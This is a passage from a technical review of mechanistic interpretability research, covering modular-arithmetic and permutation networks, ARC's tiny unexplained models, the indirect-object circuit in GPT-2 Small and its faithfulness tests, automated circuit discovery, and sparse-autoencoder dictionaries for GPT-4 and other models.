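Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the real attention a network kept. As attention increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at higher levels of attention. Some seemed to run both methods at once. But even for modular addition, the clock and the pizza together accounted for a minority of the networks trained. By a strict criterion, 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular representations, as did between 6 and 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

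### Rival accounts of shuffling

Modular addition is one example of what mathematicians call group multiplication. Another is combining shuffles. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as a single shuffle. A network trained on this task reads two shuffles and has to name the single shuffle that matches their combined effect. Two teams have reverse-engineered this network and reached different conclusions about how it works.

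Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network uses representations. A representation assigns a matrix to every shuffle so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each candidate answer. Modular addition is a special case, in which the matrices are rotations and each frequency is a different representation.

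For the network Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Using only that part of the logits cut the loss by 70%, and removing the rest made no difference. Networks trained from different random starts used different representations, so the researchers concluded that the general method is universal but the particular circuits are not.

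In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture and task. They found neurons that detect simple facts about where cards go. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number indicating whether a shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps.

Suppose the question is whether the combined shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some place, and the second shuffle moves a card from some place to place 1. The answer is yes if those two places match. Two neurons can check this. The first gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one shuffle and the same values with opposite signs for the other, then adds the two values that apply. If the places match, the values cancel and the neuron outputs zero. If they don't, the total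 is positive or negative. A neuron cannot output a negative number, so the second neuron, with all the signs reversed, detects the negative totals. There are 25 such questions for five cards, and the answers together identify the shuffle. The shuffles that send a given card to a given place form what mathematicians call a coset, and the networks also used other, less intuitive cosets.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on shuffles of five objects and 100 on shuffles of six. More than 99% of the neurons showed this pattern at least partly, and most showed it almost perfectly. Removing the neurons that didn't fit made no difference to accuracy in 126 of the 128 five-object networks. The researchers also predicted that reversing the sign of one input's values would destroy the cancellation, while reversing both would preserve it. Accuracy fell to 0% in the first case and stayed at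 100% in the second. Finally, they changed the neurons' rule from clipping negative totals to zero to taking the absolute value, so that one neuron could replace two. The loss went down even though no network had trained with the new rule, a result the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

They also proved that a network that counts shared cosets will produce logits that correlate with those the matrix account predicts, so most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits both explanations. On the evidence each team reported, the coset account looks better supported, mainly because it passed tests that could have refuted it. But it is disconcerting that two careful teams disagreed about such a small network, on a task that mathematicians understand completely.

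### Whether later work settles the matter

Later papers have narrowed the disagreement but not fully resolved it. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tested explanations with a program that uses an explanation to try to prove, for each pair of inputs, that the right answer gets the highest logit. The program assumes the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something open. With the coset explanation, the guaranteed accuracy was too low to be useful, which suggests that the explanation is incomplete even where it is right. The paper's own explanation, which again uses representations, gave meaningful guarantees for a majority of the networks.

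*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier studies disagreed even about how many frequencies a network uses. Some simple networks used every available frequency, while transformers used far fewer. The paper proposes that these variants all implement a single abstract algorithm. The clock and pizza algorithms could then both be correct descriptions at a finer level of detail.

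Modular multiplication gives more encouragement to those who expect simple explanations. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained to multiply use all the frequencies about equally, and did not attempt to write down a complete algorithm. Multiplication seemed to have a messier solution than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that it looked messy because the method of analysis was suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, since the powers 3⁰ to 3⁵ give 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 6 by 4, add their exponents, 3 and 4, to get 7. Exponents wrap round at 6, so 7 becomes 1 and the answer is 3¹ = 3, which matches the ordinary product, 24, modulo 7. Multiplication thus becomes modular addition of exponents, and when the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network's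 representation needs only a few frequencies.

A network can look complicated for two years and then turn out to be simple once somebody tries the right coordinates, so people should be slower to conclude from a failed analysis that no short explanation exists. In this case, it helped that mathematicians already knew the right coordinates.

### Tiny networks that resist explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published a collection of counter-examples called *AlgZoo* in early 2026. Its models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers say the largest model they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They don't fully understand the next largest one they worked on seriously, which has 432 parameters.

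ARC sets an unusually demanding standard for explanations. An explanation should let someone work out a model's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running the model on examples. To judge whether an understanding is full, ARC counts, in bits, the coincidences that the explanation has to take as given, then adds any remaining surprise about the model's accuracy. The total should be no more than the number of bits of selection that training put into the model.

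ARC's smallest worked example has 10 parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers. Its decision depends on a function made of six flat pieces. On four of them, a simple comparison of two coefficients shows that the model is right. On the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about 1 part in 2,000, so the model errs only when the two numbers are very close together. The implied error rate, about 1 in 13,000, is very close to the measured rate. The explanation takes about 40 bits, and ARC is fairly comfortable calling it complete.

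The 32-parameter model handles lists of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every piece would now take too long, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to cut down the work. They are less sure that they fully understand this model, but they learned enough to handcraft a version that is right 99.99% of the time.

The 432-parameter model handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC can describe 5 of its 16 neurons. Some of these track the largest number so far, and others track what the largest would be if one particular position were left out. The second quantity is useful because leaving out the largest number reveals the second-largest. ARC extended the idea into a hand-built 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained model's other neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to anything in the hand-built version,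 so it is doubtful how far the trained model uses the same method.

ARC has set an open challenge to estimate this model's accuracy from its weights as precisely as one could by running it on random examples with the same amount of computation. In a talk at the end of August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described such models as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

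Sceptics can fairly cite these results, although ARC's standard is much stricter than the one by which the modular addition work counts as a success. The comparison shows that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to explain, since the addition network has about 500 times as many weights as the model ARC failed to explain. The addition network is probably easier partly because it is almost never wrong, so an explanation only has to show why it gives the right answer. To predict an accuracy of 95.3%, an explanation also has to account for the mistakes, which needn't follow any simple rule. The same difficulty may arise with language models, which also make many mistakes.

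### Tasks with a short exact answer

Every fully explained network in this section performs a task that a person could program in a few lines. The researchers knew what the correct outputs were, could test every possible input or describe all of them mathematically, and could draw on centuries of mathematics. Stander and colleagues list most of these advantages and still found the work hard. Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models use many more circuits, on much harder tasks, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work.

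Predicting text has no known solution of this kind. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes problems with two ways of looking for one. Researchers who start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the model would first have to write down an algorithm for predicting text. They could instead start from the model and look for the parts that matter, but they may find that every part does.

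One difficulty in explaining language models is that much of what they have to learn may not follow from any rule. Early in training, the addition network had only memorised the answers to about 3,800 sums. It made no use of the five frequencies, so the short explanation did not yet apply to it. It could later learn a rule because addition follows one. No rule leads from Mongolia to Ulaanbaatar, so a model that names capitals has to store them, and there is no reason to expect a formula to summarise such facts as it did the sums.

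Other parts of predicting text resemble tasks with short answers. Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's activations when it predicts text with its activations when it labels words by part of speech. On their scale, where 1 means the two processes are indistinguishable, the average over all tokens was 0.48. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and for the punctuation that ends a sentence, both of which depend largely on grammar. The score measures only similarity and doesn't supply the algorithm, but the result fits the idea that a language model does a mixture of things, some of which, like closing a bracket, have a rule that a person could write down.

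## Circuits for single tasks in language models

Many small tasks within text prediction, such as closing a bracket, follow a rule. Researchers have picked out such tasks in language models trained on general text and looked for the parts of the model that do each one. They can do this without having to explain how the model predicts text as a whole.

### Activation patching

The search for a circuit usually starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". In a technique called activation patching, the researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations. The researcher then reruns the France prompt, but replaces the output of one component, for example an attention head, with its value from the Italy prompt. If "Rome" becomes more likely, that component carried information about the country. If nothing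 changes, it probably didn't matter for this task. The researcher repeats the swap for every component and ranks them by effect. The components with large effects, together with the connections between them, make up the candidate circuit.

Unlike a zero, the swapped-in value is one that the component produces on some input. The swap doesn't change what the two prompts have in common, such as their grammar, so the circuit explains only what makes the answers differ. Researchers usually measure the effect by the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of a particular wrong one. A difference of 1 means the right answer is about 2.7 (e) times as probable as the wrong one.

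Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, are the simplest example in language models. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, divide such a head into a query-key circuit, which determines where it attends, and an output-value circuit, which determines what it copies from there. These heads appear suddenly during training, along with a sharp drop in the model's errors. To find them, researchers feed the model a random string of tokens twice in a row. A head counts as an induction head if, in the second copy, it attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy and raises that token's probability.

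### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model performs a slightly harder task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule finds it: list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

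GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in common first names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other.

"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the circuit backwards from the model's output using path patching, a refinement of activation patching that changes a head's output only along its direct routes to a chosen later component and holds the other heads fixed. The replacement activations came from running the model on the same sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the repeated name. The resulting circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes.

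| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At "went", record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and give the same signal |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
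| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if someone removes the name movers |

Wang and colleagues checked many of these roles individually. To test whether name movers copy names, they calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the top five outputs in more than 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

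The S-inhibition heads mainly pass on where the repeated name is and only secondarily what it is, which few people would have guessed from the rule. When the researchers replaced the heads' output so that it gave the wrong position for the first "John", the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, meaning that "John" now had the higher logit on average. Giving the wrong name but the right position lowered the difference only to 1.77.

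### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for the circuit as a whole, and its results on them were mixed.

"Interpretability in the Wild" first tested its 26-head circuit for faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit alone matches the full model's performance. With every head outside the circuit fixed at its average output over sentences with three unrelated names, the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. However, a smaller circuit with about half as many heads did comparably well, so this score alone gives no reason to prefer the 26-head version.

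The second was completeness. A model might do a task in two ways at once, and a circuit containing only one of them could still be faithful. The researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal made the logit differences of the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the full model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

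Some parts of a mechanism can go unnoticed until other parts are removed. Removing all three name movers, which seemed to produce the answer, lowered the logit difference by only 5% because backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup heads result from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network, but they did not test this.

The third was minimality, meaning that no head in the circuit is superfluous. For every head, they found a set of other heads such that removing the head after removing that set changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This threshold is low. For two of the backup heads, the change was 0.04, compared with a logit difference of 3.56 in the full model.

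### What the 26 heads leave unexplained

Wang and colleagues reported that S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but said they didn't understand why. They found three other heads that influence where the S-inhibition heads attend, and suggested that these three amplify the position signal.

The unexplained role of the MLPs is a larger gap. The circuit contains only attention heads, but the researchers left every MLP running when they tested it. The 87% is therefore the performance of 26 heads plus all the MLPs, which contain about two thirds of the weights in GPT-2 Small's layers. Removing the first MLP made the model prefer the wrong name. Removing any one of the later MLPs did little, but removing all of them together brought the logit difference down to −1.1. The later MLPs therefore matter jointly, but nobody has said what they contribute.

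The circuit also doesn't explain why the model outputs a name at all. Researchers replace activations with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Those sentences also call for a name at the end, so the averages preserve that information. GPT-2 Small gives the right name an average probability of only 49%, and the logit difference compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on the task is 79.7%, compared with 99.3% for choosing between the two names.

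Such a circuit could probably explain only a small part of the model's performance. Choosing correctly between two equally likely names lowers the loss on one token by at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If such a choice came up once in every 10,000 tokens, which is a guess for illustration, a perfect explanation would account for a reduction of at most about 0.00007 nats per token in the model's average loss. Many of the same heads also have other functions. Most of the name movers, for example, help continue repeated random sequences, so even they need a longer description than the table gives.

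Wang and colleagues defend narrow studies by comparing them to research on model organisms in biology. Studying one species in detail can reveal things that are true of many others, and backup heads are a plausible example. This supports using circuits as a source of ideas about mechanisms, but leaves open how many circuits it would take to account for a whole model. Their first look at GPT-2 Medium, the next size up, gave only partial evidence that their findings carry over. A small set of heads again affected the output directly, but some of them attended to neither name.

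### Altered sentences

If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink. The model then rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the error.

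This is good evidence for the account, since it predicted a failure that the original prompts don't show. But the result also suggests that the account is incomplete, because the model still preferred the right name about three times in four, even though the rule leaves no name to output when both are repeated. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" in these sentences, which their analysis doesn't cover. They also concede that someone could have thought of repeating both names without knowing the circuit.

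Other changes did less damage. The researchers took the S-inhibition heads' output from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two mentions of "John", and swapped it into the runs on the original sentences. The average logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, which suggests that the position signal depends on the distance between the two mentions and not on their place in the sentence. On repeated strings of random tokens, two of the duplicate token heads and two of the induction heads still behaved as their names suggest. The circuit can reasonably be defended on the grounds that these heads have a stable function and that it was only ever meant to explain sentences built from the templates, but this is a narrower claim.

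### Scores that depend on the ablation

The figure of 87% depends on how the researchers switched off the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found no two alike. The methods differed in whether they replaced activations with averages or with values from a single altered prompt, whether they ablated whole heads or the connections between them, and whether they distinguished between token positions when testing the circuit.

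Miller and colleagues then tried several combinations of ablation methods on the indirect-object circuit. Ablating with values from altered prompts gave lower scores than ablating with averages, and ablating at every position lowered the scores again. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' specification, which distinguished individual connections and positions, gave a median score well over 100%. A score above 100% is no better than one below it, because the circuit then favours the right name more strongly than the model does.

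The score even depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after calculating the percentage. If the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, averaging first gives 2 out of 2.05, or 98%. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores on individual sentences spread over as much as 50 percentage points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

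The best reply to the first part of this criticism comes from the same paper. An ablation partly defines the task, so different ablations should give different circuits. Setting activations to zero destroys the information that a name comes next, so this method suits researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that decides on a name. If they take it for granted that a name comes next, they should replace activations with their averages instead.

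Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program to illustrate that whether a connection belongs to a circuit can depend on the type of ablation. One of the transformer's connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing. In earlier work, three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit. All three found it perfectly once "correct" was defined using the same ablation as the search.

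This reply seems right about the choice of ablation, but it doesn't account for the spread between sentences. A circuit that is much too strong on some sentences and much too weak on others can match the model on average without working as the model does.

### Statistical tests of known circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked whether published circuits have the properties that an ideal circuit would have. They set three strict tests:

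- Equivalence. On a random prompt, the circuit should outperform the full model about as often as the model outperforms the circuit.
- Independence. With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's performance should be unrelated to how well the full model does on the same prompt.
- Minimality. Removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a path added at random.

Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests, which suggests that the tests are sound. In small transformers, an induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, while a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions passed only the minimality test. The indirect-object circuit failed all three, as did a GPT-2 Small circuit for choosing a year later than a given one.

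Failing the equivalence test is only weak evidence against a circuit, because the test counts how often the circuit outperforms the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that is slightly weaker than the model on every sentence fails, just as a useless one does, so a circuit with 87% of the model's logit difference had little chance of passing. Shi and colleagues call tests like this one stringent, and they also ran a more forgiving one that compared each circuit with 100 random circuits of a given size. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so it clearly captures something important.

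The minimality result is harder to dismiss. Removing about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, or about 50% of those in the year circuit, doesn't reduce faithfulness much. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who tested heads instead of connections and could remove other heads first. But it means the published explanation is longer than necessary for the behaviour it covers.

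Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the common argument that a circuit must be responsible for a task because removing it ruins performance. When they removed the indirect-object circuit by replacing its values with values from altered prompts, performance fell more than when they removed the entire model the same way. Damage that large comes partly from the replacement values, so it is weak evidence that the circuit is responsible for the task.

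### Causal scrubbing

None of these scores tests whether the parts of a circuit compute what they are said to compute. Wang and colleagues' 87% shows that 26 heads are nearly enough for the task, with the MLPs running, but it would be the same if every label in the table were wrong. Their evidence for the labels comes from separate experiments.

*Causal Scrubbing* sets a stricter standard. It comes from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Wang and colleagues did their work. A hypothesis about a network implies that some activations are interchangeable. For example, if a component only detects whether a number is even, replacing its activation on 4 with its activation on 18 should make no difference. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that the hypothesis allows, both inside and outside the circuit, and checks whether the behaviour persists. To test an S-inhibition head this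 way, a researcher would have to state exactly what information it passes on, then swap in its output from other sentences that agree on that information.

Redwood Research applied the method to induction in a small language model and to a network that checks whether brackets balance. Both tests led the researchers to refine their account of the mechanism. The induction result fits the view in the 2023 dialogue that strict induction is only a small part of what induction heads do.

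One practical objection to causal scrubbing is that the full test is often infeasible. It treats every path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Researchers at Redwood later dropped the requirement to explain each component and tested only which paths matter. Defenders of ordinary circuit work can fairly say that a map of the relevant parts is useful even before anyone can explain what each part does.

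A hypothesis can also pass the test without explaining anything. For example, the hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters passes perfectly because it allows no swaps.

### Automated circuit discovery

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search with a program called ACDC, which works backwards through the network, ablates each connection in turn and discards those that make little difference to the model's output. ACDC is now mainly of historical interest, because testing connections one by one is too slow for large models.

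Faster methods estimate all the effects at once. Attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation by the slope of the logit difference with respect to that activation:

effect ≈ (value on altered prompt − value on original prompt) × slope

If an activation would go from 2 to 5 and the slope is 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.3. The estimate is inaccurate when the slope changes between those two values, so newer versions average the slope over several points in that range, a technique called integrated gradients.

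The main test of these methods is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which covers the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. *MIB* splits faithfulness into two scores. One rewards finding the components that help with the task, and the other measures how closely the circuit matches the model's behavior, including the model's errors. Each score combines results from ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them.

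Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall. On the second score, where 0 is perfect and random circuits get about 0.75, the best methods reached 0.01 for Llama-3.1 8B on the indirect-object task. On the harder science questions, the best score was 0.18. Patching every connection individually gives the exact effect of each one, but it was not always better than the estimates. On the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, it scored 0.49, compared with 0.01 for the best estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they ran it on fewer examples, or because the effect of removing one connection doesn't predict the effect of removing many together.

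These results show progress in locating circuits, but less in finding short explanations. The second score weights each range of sizes by its width, so circuits with under 10% of the connections contribute only a tenth of it. A method whose circuits failed completely at sizes up to 2% of the connections and worked perfectly from 5% would still score about 0.03. By a rough count, Llama-3.1 8B has a million connections between heads and MLPs, so a circuit with 1% of them has ten thousand, and the benchmark doesn't assess what any of them do. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model with a known circuit for the indirect-object task. The best method ranked a connection in that circuit above one outside it 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

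*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, which reports a competition on the benchmark later that year, found that it helped to combine several methods and to filter out components with unstable effects. AI agents may eventually do more of the search, but the indirect-object circuit is now a poor test for them because they may remember it rather than discover it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints GPT-5's description of the circuit, which gets the main classes of heads right but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

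A separate part of the benchmark is closer to causal scrubbing, because it tests a claim about what a model computes. In 17 + 25, a person carries a 1 from the units to the tens. If a model represents the carry somewhere, replacing that representation with the one from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change its answer from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues searched Llama-3.1 8B for such a representation. With the best method, at the best layer, the model's answers matched the prediction 65% of the time. The model gets 96% of these additions right, so it must handle carrying somehow. Either it does so without representing a single carried digit in one place, or the search failed to find that representation.

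## Dictionaries of features and how much of a model they capture

The circuits found for single tasks consist of attention heads and MLPs, and most of these components do several jobs at once. Sharkey and colleagues argue that neurons, heads and layers are poor units for decomposing a network. The most popular alternative is the sparse autoencoder, the kind of learned dictionary that researchers used to find extra curve detectors in InceptionV1. Because a dictionary could in principle cover everything a layer represents, and not just one task as a circuit does, researchers can use it to estimate how much of a whole model they have captured.

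### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the list of activations at one token position. The encoder gives every entry in the dictionary a strength, and the decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here z is the list of strengths, x̂ is the reconstruction, and b and c are constants. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the columns of W_dec are the directions. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

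‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on using many entries at once, which drives most strengths to zero.

In the earlier example, two neurons hold three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second feature is active, at strength 2, then x = (−1, 1.73). An encoder that projects x onto each direction gets −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0. The decoder returns 2 × (−0.5, 0.87), which equals x apart from rounding. If λ is 0.1, the total loss is 0.2, all of it from the penalty. Both neurons are active, so neither would have revealed the feature by itself.

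Superposition makes sparse autoencoders a natural tool, because it implies that a layer's activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, and a sparse autoencoder fits sums of this form. But training produces a dictionary whether or not the model works this way. Researchers call the dictionary's entries features, but showing that the model uses them takes separate evidence.

The penalty also makes training underestimate the strength of every feature. In the example, a strength of 1.95 gives a slightly lower loss than the correct value of 2. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided the underestimate by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths for each token, a design known as TopK.

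### Millions of features in Claude and GPT-4

In 2024, Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers turned it up, the model kept bringing up the bridge in its answers. Gao and colleagues, who count a feature as dead if it hasn't been active in 10 million tokens, report that only about 12 million of the features were alive.

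Gao's team at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 activations taken five-sixths of the way through the network, using 40 billion tokens of text. Only 7% of the features were dead. One feature responds to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. OpenAI acknowledged in *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024) that many of the others are still hard to interpret. Some activate with no clear pattern, and some also respond to text unrelated to their apparent meaning.

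Even a perfectly readable dictionary of this size would be a long explanation. At 50 bytes each, labels for the 16 million entries would take up 800 megabytes, more than 2,600 times the size of the hypothetical 300-kilobyte manual. The labels would also describe only what GPT-4 represents at one point in the network, not how it computes those features or what it does with them.

### How much of GPT-4 the dictionary captured

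To measure coverage, researchers replace the activations at the chosen layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, run the rest of the model as usual, and measure how much the loss rises. The older score, loss recovery, compares this rise with the rise caused by setting the layer's activations to zero. By that measure, the GPT-4 dictionary recovered 98.2% of the model's performance. Gao and colleagues thought this figure was misleading, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a very poor reconstruction scores well.

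They proposed a measure based on training, which can be called pretraining compute recovered:

pretraining compute recovered = C(loss with the reconstruction) / C(loss of the full model)

C(L) is the training compute that a language model of the same kind needs to reach a loss of L. With one layer's activations replaced, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute.

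The figures of 98.2% and 10% describe the same dictionary, and both can be right. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, and zeroing the activations raises it to 12. A reconstruction that closes 98.2% of that gap leaves a loss of 2.18 nats. Language models improve so slowly with extra compute that removing the remaining 0.18 nats could plausibly take ten times as much training.

A model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute still writes fluent text and knows many facts, so the dictionary probably holds more than a tenth of what GPT-4 knows. But it probably misses much of what GPT-4 learned late in training.

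The 10% figure is a generous estimate of how much of GPT-4 anyone has explained, for two reasons. The test replaced activations at only one point, while the rest of the network ran normally and unexplained. Transcoders are meant to fill that gap by imitating what a layer computes instead of only what it represents. The figure also counts every feature in the dictionary, whether or not anyone understands it.

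### What the dictionaries leave out

Larger dictionaries capture more, but with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 dictionaries. With 32 features active at a time, it works out at roughly

unexplained share of the variance = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

where n is the number of entries. For 16 million entries, the first term is about 0.10, so the dictionary would miss about 30% of the variance in the activations. Halving the first term would take about 70 times as many entries, or more than a billion. This is in line with OpenAI's own estimate that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features.

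The second term does not shrink as the dictionary grows. It falls only slightly, to about 0.18, if 128 features may be active instead of 32. Gao and colleagues had not expected this floor, and suggested that the activations might contain some other kind of structure, or unstructured noise. The floor is an extrapolation from a fitted curve, so a different training method might lower it.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this unexplained remainder, or error, in Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used linear regressions to predict the error from the original activations. Depending on the dictionary, the regressions explained 15 to 72% of the variance in the error itself and 70 to 95% of the variance in its size, so the errors are far from random. The dictionaries seem to mostly fail to learn some parts of the activations,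 and large dictionaries have high error on the same tokens as small ones.

The rest of the error, which a linear regression can't predict, is harder to reduce with larger dictionaries. In the middle layers, it stayed about the same size even when dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude, as long as the number of active features stayed fixed. A better encoder barely reduced it either. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on this part alone, it left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. This part of the error also made the model's predictions worse, raising the loss roughly in proportion to the error's size.

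This is evidence that no list of single directions, however long, will give a complete and sparse description of these layers. It is weaker evidence against a short explanation of another kind. Engels and colleagues could predict up to about 10% of the total error from the dictionaries of neighbouring components, so some of the error may be explained by how the model computed the activations.

### Features that do not fit one direction

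Some features need more than one direction. Earlier work by Engels and others found that Mistral and Llama models represent days of the week as points on a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. Other researchers found "onion-like" features in small recurrent networks that do not lie in any linear subspace. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has to cover a circle with several entries, as it does with InceptionV1's curves. Grouping directions into blocks might help here too.

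A larger dictionary also often replaces a feature from a smaller one with several more specific features, which researchers call feature splitting. A related problem is feature absorption, where a specific feature activates in place of a general one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a dictionary with one feature for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The "lion" feature can take over, so that the general feature does not activate on "lion". "Starts with L" then looks like a good explanation of the general feature, but it has exceptions that are hard to guess. An accurate explanation would be longer because it would have to list them.

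Researchers choose the number of features in a dictionary before training it, and because of splitting, that number isn't a fact about the model. This makes it hard to say, even in principle, how long a complete explanation in terms of features would be.

### Dictionaries from different random starts

If a dictionary contains the features that a model uses, a second dictionary trained on the same activations should contain them too. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training dictionaries that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if the other dictionary had a feature whose direction was within about 45 degrees of its own. Only 30% of the features were shared in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries per dictionary, and 42% in Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the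 other eight.

Larger dictionaries overlapped less, so dictionaries with millions of entries may share even fewer of their features. Overlap was higher after longer training and for older designs that use a sparsity penalty instead of TopK. Many of the unshared features were interpretable, so any single dictionary probably misses many features that could be understood. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

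A larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), gives a more favourable picture. The researchers trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries each on GPT-2. A feature had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing in another dictionary, and most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never. The researchers then compared the effects of removing stable and unstable features. Unstable features are active less than half as often, so they removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

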